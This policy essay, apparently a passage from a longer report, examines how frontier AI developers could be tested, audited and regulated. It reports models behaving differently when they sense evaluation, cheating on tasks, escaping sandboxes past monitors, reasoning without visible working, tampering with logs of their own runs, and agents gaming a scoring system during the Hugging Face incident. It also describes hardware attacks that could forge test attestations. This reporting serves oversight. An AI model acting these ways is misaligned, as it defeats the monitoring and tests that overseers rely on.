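Physical attacks are a more immediate worry. In October 2025 university researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on enclaves in Intel and AMD processors. The attacks required physical access to the server and less than about $1,000 of equipment. The researchers could read protected data and, in some cases, extract the keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key can produce a validly signed record of a test that never took place. Intel and AMD responded that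 they had not designed these products to withstand attackers with physical access.

A few months earlier, Schnabl and colleagues had assumed that memory encryption would stop physical attackers. The October attacks weaken that assumption for the Intel and AMD enclaves the team suggested as alternatives, though they didn't cover the Amazon enclaves used in the team's prototype.

This is a modest risk for most customers of a cloud provider, because the provider has little to gain from breaking into its own servers. But an AI developer that runs a safety test in its own data center has both physical access and a motive. Having to buy $1,000 worth of equipment would not deter a developer if a passing score were worth $500 million.

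The test could instead run in a data center that a neutral party guards. This would work for a test that takes a few days. The same arrangement would be much harder for the servers that handle customers' requests, since a large developer has several sites and hundreds of thousands of chips.

Another option is to repeat the test on chips from two makers and believe the score only if both chips sign it. But Schnabl and colleagues note that a single broken enclave is enough to leak the model or the questions. If each type of chip had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that a cheat could forge both signatures would be 0.25%, but the chance of a leak would rise from 5% to almost 10%. A developer that fears theft of its weights might reasonably refuse.

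Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem because their security doesn't depend on who owns the machine. That is a good reason to keep funding research on them, even though enclaves are far more practical today.

### Tests that miss the danger

A chip that works as intended will still sign the result of a bad test. The questions might be too easy, or they might measure what a model knows when the danger lies in what it does with internet access. Developers also change the instructions, tools and filters around a model without changing its weights. These changes could make the product more dangerous, but the hash of the weights would stay the same, so an attestation that covered only the weights would not reveal them.

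Frontier models can also often tell when someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

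A model can notice a test and still behave as it normally would, so the 96% figure doesn't show how misleading the scores are. Anthropic came closer to measuring this by looking for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes the company for giving little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

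Two small pieces of evidence suggest that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

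The other evidence is OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to the results. Telling them the evaluation's purpose did change the results, and giving them a false purpose changed them in the opposite direction. This fits peralice's result, because the added line disclosed that the benchmark was about behavior. But all six models in the OpenAI study did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real work, so a test score can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

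If a regulator allowed a model to cheat in at most 10% of runs on peralice's task, Fable 5.2 would pass with the extra line and fail without it. A chip could produce a valid signature for either result.

Auditors could make tests harder for a model to recognize by basing them on real work. An enclave would let an auditor replay customers' conversations for this purpose without anyone reading them. Developers can also monitor models in use. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes combining fixed tests with monitoring and audits that try to provoke bad behavior, and acknowledges that each has limits.

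Monitoring can fail to detect a model's escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. Mythos 5.2, tested with its developer's safeguards off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

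Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only with six-minute problems. A model that can reason that much without writing could plan some misbehavior and leave no text for a monitor to read. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or that requires long reasoning.

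Signing monitoring logs makes later tampering detectable. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own runs. If a separate machine hashed and signed each entry as it arrived, an entry that an agent later rewrote would no longer match its signed hash.

### Higher detection, same penalty

A developer has reason to comply when p × S ≥ g, where p is the chance of punishment, S is the penalty, and g is the gain from breaking the rule. Attestation can raise p. Suppose a developer could gain $500 million by inventing a passing test score. If requiring attested tests raised p from 10% to 90%, the penalty needed to deter the lie would fall from $5 billion to about $556 million.

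Attestation does not change the penalty, S. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would be far too small to deter a developer even if detection were certain, so a regulator, a court or a gatekeeper has to impose a larger penalty.

An industry body could also use attestation to give the government the proof of strictness that van Koten's model requires. A log of signed tests would let a public agency confirm that the body had run every test it promised, using the questions it had committed to in advance. The agency would still need experts to judge whether the questions were hard enough.

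Attestation improves detection only of violations inside the attested system, and a developer can cheat outside it. If faking a score carried a 90% chance of punishment and secretly using an untested model carried a 10% chance, a developer who wanted to cheat would use the untested model. To raise that 10%, an overseer needs people who can walk through data centers, compare the developer's list of chips with its purchases and electricity bills, and talk to the developer's staff.

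## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors

Many of the people who inspect an AI developer's data centers and interview its staff are likely to be private auditors. In most industries a company chooses and pays its own auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, because a company that dislikes an honest report can hire a different auditor the next year.

A firm obeys a rule when p × S ≥ g, and the same condition applies to auditors. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the client for five more years if its reports are favorable. Honestly reporting that a model is unsafe could cost the auditor $5 million. If a false report has a 20% chance of discovery, the auditor must stand to lose at least $25 million to deter it from filing one. If someone else picked the auditor and paid a fixed fee, the auditor would have no future business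 to protect, and a much smaller penalty would be enough.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this idea in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator.

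The scheme's formal rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out. Some auditors were probably inventing their measurements. The regulator didn't trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review.

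The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 of them under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a new system, which ran for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
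4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution under each system.

| | Old rules | New rules |
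|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that re-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between auditors and re-checks in the share of all readings within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, but the re-checks found that 59% broke it. The new rules removed most but not all of the false reports. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better firms choosing to take part.

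About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Giving a few extreme readings less weight reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened more than 70% of the time to close the plant or cut off its power. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. The worst polluters therefore had the most to lose from an honest audit. The trial is good evidence for using private auditors to supply a public regulator with information, but it can't show what auditors would achieve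 without a regulator.

The experiment also can't show which reform mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, that they brought benefits of $7,300. They warned that the results might fade if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

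### What happened when a third rating agency grew

In principle, competition could be a simpler remedy, since an auditor with a reputation for accuracy could win business from a careless one. Credit ratings offer a test. A company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate the risk of default, and investors use the rating for free.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated credit rating in the United States. Between 1997 and 2007, a smaller agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the median industry to about a third. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the effect of this competition by using the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others.

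Moody's and S&P gave higher and less informative ratings where Fitch had a larger share. In one test, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the value of a good reputation. A strict agency annoys customers today in the hope that investors' trust will earn it more later. If competitors will take much of that later business, the agency gains less by being strict.

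Other researchers disagree about the effect. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) also used Fitch's market share, but after trying to control for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between that share and the level of ratings. However, HKUST's *Market power and credit ratings globally and Japan* (2023) summarizes a study which found that S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose after American regulators recognized a Japanese agency and S&P lost market power in Japan.

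Competition can also help in some settings. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which ratings of insurance companies improved when S&P entered a market that previously had only one agency. They also cite a study that found benefits from competition among stock analysts, whom investors pay indirectly through their trading business. The evidence suggests that competition is an unreliable safeguard when the company under review pays, though it doesn't show that competition always makes auditors lenient.

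### Competing AI verifiers

Some proposals call for licensing several private verifiers and letting developers choose among them. Developers could then shop for a lenient verifier more easily than bond issuers can shop for a lenient rating agency. Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay for the rating, because they can work from published accounts. An AI verifier needs access to unreleased models and internal records, so a developer could shut out a strict verifier by refusing to cooperate.

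Accuracy would also be harder to reward in AI auditing than in credit rating. Investors can eventually compare ratings with defaults, although a bond may take 10 or 20 years to mature. AI catastrophes may be too rare to test auditors' judgments even over that period.

Supporters reply that licensing verifiers and having the government decide how much risk to allow would keep verifiers from competing to be lenient. They would compete instead to find the cheapest reliable way of meeting the government's limit. A verifier that approved unsafe developers would lose its license and all its business.

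*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, a study of government debt ratings, gives this reply some support. It found signs that a smaller agency, DBRS, had used lenient ratings to gain business, but also that stronger regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings. A license alone is not enough, since Becker and Milbourn found that rating quality fell even though the SEC had formally recognized Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

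The government would therefore have to check the verifiers' work and set a goal it could measure. "No more than a one in a million chance of a catastrophe" would not qualify because nobody can observe that chance. A limit on how often a model helps testers with a specified dangerous task would be easier to check, but a developer could meet it and still create other dangers.

### Auditing the whole company

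Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for auditing frontier AI developers. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft or sabotage of the developer's technology, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They would check whether the developer's claims were true and whether its practices met its own standards and outside ones.

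The plan calls for auditing the company rather than a single model, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. A developer might pass an audit of its main product while its staff used a more dangerous model, or protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed on an internal server.

The plan's four levels of assurance differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain.

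| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, test logs, computing records, interviews across the company | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
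| 3 | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models and training data, with authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring system; collusion among several parties |
| 4 | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that no expert has foreseen |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, given investment in common methods and better ways of protecting trade secrets.

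An audit would also expire when its assumptions stopped being true. Auditors might review a developer's management once or twice a year, examine each major release or accident as it happened, and use software to watch for daily changes to the developer's products. If the developer replaced a safety filter, its certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until an auditor reviewed the change.

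To protect auditors' independence, the plan would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require a waiting period for people moving between auditing and industry jobs. It would also standardize contracts and ban fees that depend on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues don't consider these rules sufficient, because an auditor might still hope for future work from the developer. At level 3 and above, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit.

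Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors for their speed and expertise, and to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. But they reject a purely private system and propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit that the US Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise accounting firms. Governments would approve the new body's standards, and it would inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work.

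Several of the plan's contributors work for organizations that already evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to treat their case for private auditors with caution, though the plan would also subject those organizations to much closer supervision. A bigger weakness is that the plan doesn't settle which safety standards auditors should apply. Existing laws contain few detailed standards, so an auditor may have to judge a developer mainly against its own promises.

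### What outside evaluators can see now

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary customers, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few had more access, usually under confidential contracts that gave developers substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of their evaluations. Developers often updated their systems without letting evaluators test them again.

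In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave unusually deep access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. They let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence to study whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over its public report. Outsiders can therefore trust that the conclusions are METR's own, but can't check all the evidence behind them.

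After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They worked there for a total of six days, according to the copy of their report at beSpacific (2026). The report says OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies.

The visit produced evidence that a test of the finished product could not have. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a universal way to cheat on a cybersecurity test, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating. But OpenAI chose which week counted as part of the incident, and the investigators focused mostly on that week.

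METR wants more access after serious incidents. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR argues that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst cases and be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

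Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has also examined models before their release. In 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, but it had no power to delay the release. Anthropic published the advice and said it had largely fixed the problem in the final model.

### Who pays the evaluators

Donations fund METR, so it doesn't need to please developers to earn a fee. METR's *Why donate?* describes independent funding as part of how the group keeps its research accurate. But developers give METR free model access and computing credits, which it uses for both research and evaluations. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw the access and credits.

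METR tells donors that it can't accept money from employees of frontier AI companies or money given at their direction. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an undated post on behalf of METR, described a looser rule that allowed some employees to give, as long as their donations made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule gives outsiders less reason to worry about conflicts of interest. But METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that its confidentiality policy covers funding and relationships with AI companies, so outsiders may not see every possible conflict.

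Donors can have influence of their own. Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, also relies mainly on donations. Its *Support us* page lists a single grant of $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A group that depends on one large donor is independent of developers but has to keep that donor's support.

### The shortage of independent experts

Nobody seems to know how many people could audit a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend funding regular estimates of the field's capacity. They describe the pool of technical experts as small, and many own shares in the companies they would audit. Excluding all these shareholders might leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would let some work on narrow technical questions if they disclosed their holdings.

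Pay makes the shortage worse. Barnes says that METR's fundraising limits its hiring, especially as salaries at AI companies rise rapidly. Brundage and colleagues suggest training university researchers, who have many of the necessary skills and might welcome the extra income.

Basic audits may need fairly few people. Suppose five developers each release six major models a year, and each audit takes four people six weeks. That is 720 weeks of work, or 15 full-time auditors if each works 48 weeks a year. Repeating a fifth of the audits would take three more auditors. At $1 million a year each, the 18 auditors would cost $18 million, less than four hours of Anthropic's revenue at the pace of its $11.5 billion quarter. Deeper audits would need many more people, but developers could easily pay for them. The difficulty is finding qualified people who don't depend on a developer.

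### Assigning auditors and paying them

The Gujarat trial supports barring companies from choosing or paying their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues doubt that either change would work well alone. If plants still chose their auditors, those paid from a central fund would have reason to be lenient in order to be picked again. If the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements, a randomly assigned auditor might still invent them.

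A purely random choice would suit AI less well, because it might send an expert on biological weapons to inspect a data center. A public agency or supervised industry body could instead keep a list of qualified teams for each kind of work and choose from that. It could pay them from a charge on all developers, so that no developer controlled an auditor's income. Accounting rules often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. Frontier AI auditors would struggle to meet that standard if developers paid them directly, because even an auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each.

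Assigning auditors wouldn't remove a developer's control over access. A plant in Gujarat couldn't easily hide its chimney from an auditor, but an AI developer can withhold a model or answer questions slowly. An assigned auditor would need a right to see the evidence and someone to enforce that right. Nobody has run a comparable trial on AI developers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Rotating auditors and repeating their work

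Making companies change auditors regularly is a weaker remedy. Gujarat already limited an auditor to three consecutive years at a plant, and false reports were still common. An auditor who must leave one client still wants a reputation for leniency to attract the next one. Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation for American company auditors in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it.

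Rotation also loses what an auditor has learned about a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as one surely would at a frontier developer. An assigned auditor might stay for three years, while a different team repeats some of its work.

Better evidence supports repeating auditors' work to check it. Late in the Gujarat trial, auditors who had recently been re-checked at a plant under the old rules reported more accurately at other plants under those rules. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that the risk of a re-check changed auditors' behavior even without the other reforms.

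A second team could repeat a sample of an AI auditor's tests, with signed records to confirm that both teams used the same model. Differences between their results would be harder to interpret than differences between pollution readings. One team might get a dangerous answer because it asked better questions, and neither team would know how many dangerous answers both had missed. Paying auditors to agree with each other could discourage unusual tests. A bonus for finding a serious problem that another team could reproduce might work better, though it would also need a trial.

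### Holding auditors liable and publishing their findings

An auditor that could lose money for careless work would have a reason to be thorough, but a frontier model could cause far more harm than an audit firm could pay for. An auditor that earned $500,000 from a job and risked a billion-dollar lawsuit might refuse to examine the most dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues therefore favor legal protection for auditors that follow good practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue.

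Losing a license is a more practical threat, but Gujarat had that penalty before the trial, and auditors still filed false reports because nobody regularly checked them. Personal responsibility may also help. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. There is little evidence on how much liability would make an AI auditor careful without driving it out of the market.

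The Gujarat auditors sent their reports to the plant and the regulator, so the trial did not test the effect of publication. Publishing a conclusion is not enough to keep it reliable, since credit ratings were public throughout the period in which Becker and Milbourn found that rating quality declined. Outsiders also need to know what the auditor tested, what access it requested and what the developer refused.

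Some details have to stay secret because they would help someone build a weapon or steal a model. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. If the regulator always received the full report, it could act on a damaging finding even if the developer kept that finding from the public.

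## What the state must keep and what the law lets it delegate

The US Federal Aviation Administration had ample legal power over Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX airliner, but it didn't know enough about the plane to use that power well. A public agency that backs up a private overseer can easily end up in the same position. To be a credible backstop, the agency needs its own access to information, staff who can judge the private body's work, the power to change rules and reopen cases, and a penalty it is willing to use.

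The agency would need sources of information other than the private body, which could leave out whatever it had skipped or ignored. The agency would need the right to enter developers' offices, question their staff and read raw results. Employees of the developers and of the private body would also need a way to contact the agency directly.

The agency needs far fewer experts than the private body does. Suppose the private body runs 100 safety tests a year and does 20 of them badly. If the agency repeated ten of the 100, chosen at random, it would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one bad test. Its staff would still have to be good enough to recognize a bad test.

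The state's power to reopen cases must cover models that the private body has cleared. An agency whose only penalties are abolishing the private body or permanently closing a developer will hesitate to use either. A threat to suspend one model for two weeks would be much more credible.

### What the FAA delegated and what it missed

Under a system that Boeing and the FAA began using in 2009, Boeing chose and paid employees who confirmed on the FAA's behalf that the company's designs met federal rules. About 1,500 people worked in this unit, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. By late 2016 the FAA had handed the unit 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX. Each plan set out how Boeing would show that a part of the plane complied. Much of this delegation was sensible. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8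 billion to do all such work itself.

The danger came from a flight-control program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down to correct the plane's handling in certain maneuvers. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS would move the stabilizer, a surface on the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees in rare high-speed conditions. In 2016 Boeing extended the program to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, based on data from a single sensor. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not, because Boeing had not given the agency certification documents describing it. Boeing asked the training officials for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed.

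Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS fault within four seconds, but in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. A House committee found that at least four employees in Boeing's certification unit, who were formally acting for the FAA, knew about this test and that none of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the unit's employees reported undue pressure from the company.

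In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed 189 people. In December FAA staff estimated that the design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people in March 2019. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did.

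Delegation helps explain why the FAA certified a dangerous design, but not why the agency let the fleet keep flying in the months between the crashes, when it had its own estimate of the risk and the power to ground the planes. Better information would not have been enough unless the agency had also been more willing to act on it.

### The FAA after the crashes

Congress tightened the FAA's system of delegation in December 2020. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them. The FAA approves each employee who will act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees face fines. For certain critical designs, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates any of the work. The FAA had already taken back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX before Congress acted.

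Those reforms concentrated on design, and the next serious failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. The FAA's administrator admitted that the agency had been "too hands-off" and had focused too much on auditing paperwork. The FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and capped production of the plane at 38 a month.

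The cap was a penalty the FAA could realistically use. Airlines have only two large manufacturers to buy from, so the FAA could never credibly threaten to close Boeing. The cap cost Boeing money every month, and the FAA could relax it in stages.

In 2025 the FAA began returning work to Boeing. It renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June, and from late September it let Boeing approve some finished planes for delivery, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare the two groups' results. If Boeing's inspectors keep finding fewer faults than the FAA's, they are probably missing some. In October the FAA also raised Boeing's production cap to 42 planes a month.

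The Justice Department criminally charged Boeing in 2021 with deceiving the FAA about MCAS. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the department's request, after Boeing agreed to a $1.1 billion settlement.

A frontier AI developer could create the same gap by giving a model new tools after an industry body has tested it. Requiring developers to report such changes to both the public agency and the industry body would make the gap less likely.

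### Private bodies that use public power

The US Constitution also limits what a private body can do, however competent it is. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help govern only if it is subordinate to a public agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two Supreme Court cases about coal. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours that bound their smaller competitors. In 1940 it upheld a scheme in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

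The Court applied the same test in 2025 to a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission calculate telephone companies' contributions to a public fund. Challengers complained that the commission rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court found it enough that nothing took effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

A scheme can therefore be constitutional and still work badly, because judges ask whether the agency could refuse approval, and an agency that approves everything without reading it still passes that test.

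The doctrine has already limited FINRA. FINRA had ordered a broker, Alpine Securities, to stop misusing customers' money. It later accused the firm of defying the order and began a fast-track case to expel it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business before the SEC could reverse the decision, so a private body would in effect have had the final word. The preliminary ruling let the hearing go ahead and left open whether the rest of FINRA's enforcement is lawful. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

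The same reasoning would also be a problem for a private AI body that could block a model's release. A two-month delay might erase much of a developer's lead, and winning an appeal afterwards would not restore it. But if every order to block a release had to wait for an agency's review, a dangerous model might be released before the review was finished. Congress could avoid both problems by making it illegal to release certain models until the agency had confirmed the private body's decision, and by giving the agency a few days to do so. The Cato Institute recommends such fixed deadlines, along with rules on whether a developer may release a model under temporary safeguards while it appeals.

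### Two courts on horse racing

In 2020, Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private regulator for thoroughbred racing, and appointed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to oversee it. At first the FTC could not reject the authority's rules on policy grounds. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's view. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this arrangement unconstitutional in November 2022. Within six weeks, Congress gave the FTC power to rewrite the rules.

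The dispute then moved to enforcement. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional because it could investigate, search, fine and sue without the FTC's permission. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, compared the arrangement to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets. The mayor might cancel a ticket later, but the enthusiasts would still be enforcing the law, and many cases would never reach the mayor because drivers would settle.

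The racing authority pointed out that courts had accepted FINRA. Duncan answered that the SEC has much more control over FINRA than the FTC has over the authority. The SEC has all the powers in the table, and those powers also make a good checklist for a backstop.

| Power | Does the FTC have it over racing? | What an AI agency could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Change the private body's rules | Yes, since December 2022 | Replacing a discredited test |
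| Cancel a penalty | Yes, after the authority has imposed it | Lifting an unjustified suspension |
| Investigate firms itself | No | Following up a warning that the body ignored |
| Sue firms itself | No | Stopping a release that the body had allowed |
| Remove the body's directors | No | Replacing directors who protect a member |
| Withdraw the body's powers | No | Starting again with a different body |

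The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the authority lacks the final say over rules and enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The Sixth Circuit thought the FTC could use its new rulemaking power to make the authority ask permission before it acts. The Fifth Circuit thought this would amount to an agency rewriting a statute.

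In early September 2026, petitions from both cases were pending at the Supreme Court. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal government had asked the justices to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The Fifth Circuit took no position on FINRA, but a Supreme Court ruling on racing would probably affect any AI body with similar powers.

Some critics think more supervision cannot cure the problem. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA's officials enforce federal law and must therefore be appointed as the Constitution requires for federal officers, usually through nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, takes the same view of directors to whom Congress has given government power. The Fifth Circuit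 rejected this argument for the racing authority, which it considered private because the government does not appoint its directors.

That leaves few ways to structure an AI body. If the government has too little control over it, delegating power to it breaks the nondelegation rule. If the government creates it and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors, courts may treat it as part of the government, as they did Amtrak, the national passenger railroad. Its directors might then have to be appointed as federal officers, and the body would lose much of the independence its supporters want.

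### Presidential control after Trump v. Slaughter

President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in March 2025, although the law allowed dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court sided with the president. The decision struck down most of the limits protecting regulatory agencies' independence, according to Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*. Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, asks whether agencies that Congress meant to be independent can lawfully continue to exist.

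Thomas thinks the ruling strengthens the case for an SRO, because the president cannot dismiss a private board. He would give board members staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them.

That protection could be hard to defend in court. The Fifth Circuit counted the racing authority's sole power to remove its own directors against it, whereas the SEC can remove FINRA's directors for cause. Thomas's plan does better on other points, because the plan's supervisor could bring its own cases against developers and sanction the SRO for failing to enforce its rules.

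An SRO has a reason to be strict if it expects the government to step in when it is lax. A president who opposed AI regulation could order the supervisor never to step in, and the board, though still independent, would lose much of its reason to police its members. A president who wanted to punish a particular developer could have the supervisor change rules or refuse to approve them. Thomas would limit this by requiring the supervisor to give reasons, invite public comment and stay within listed subjects, with courts settling disputes. These requirements would help against meddling but would do little about a supervisor that failed to act.

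### When rivals may agree on safety

Antitrust law stops competitors from agreeing to restrict output or shut out rivals, so it also limits what an industry body can do without the state. About 600 private organizations set standards in the United States, and courts have usually tolerated them. Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, thinks a properly run standards body is a better way to handle AI risks than legislation, which he considers too political and too slow (*Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, 2026).

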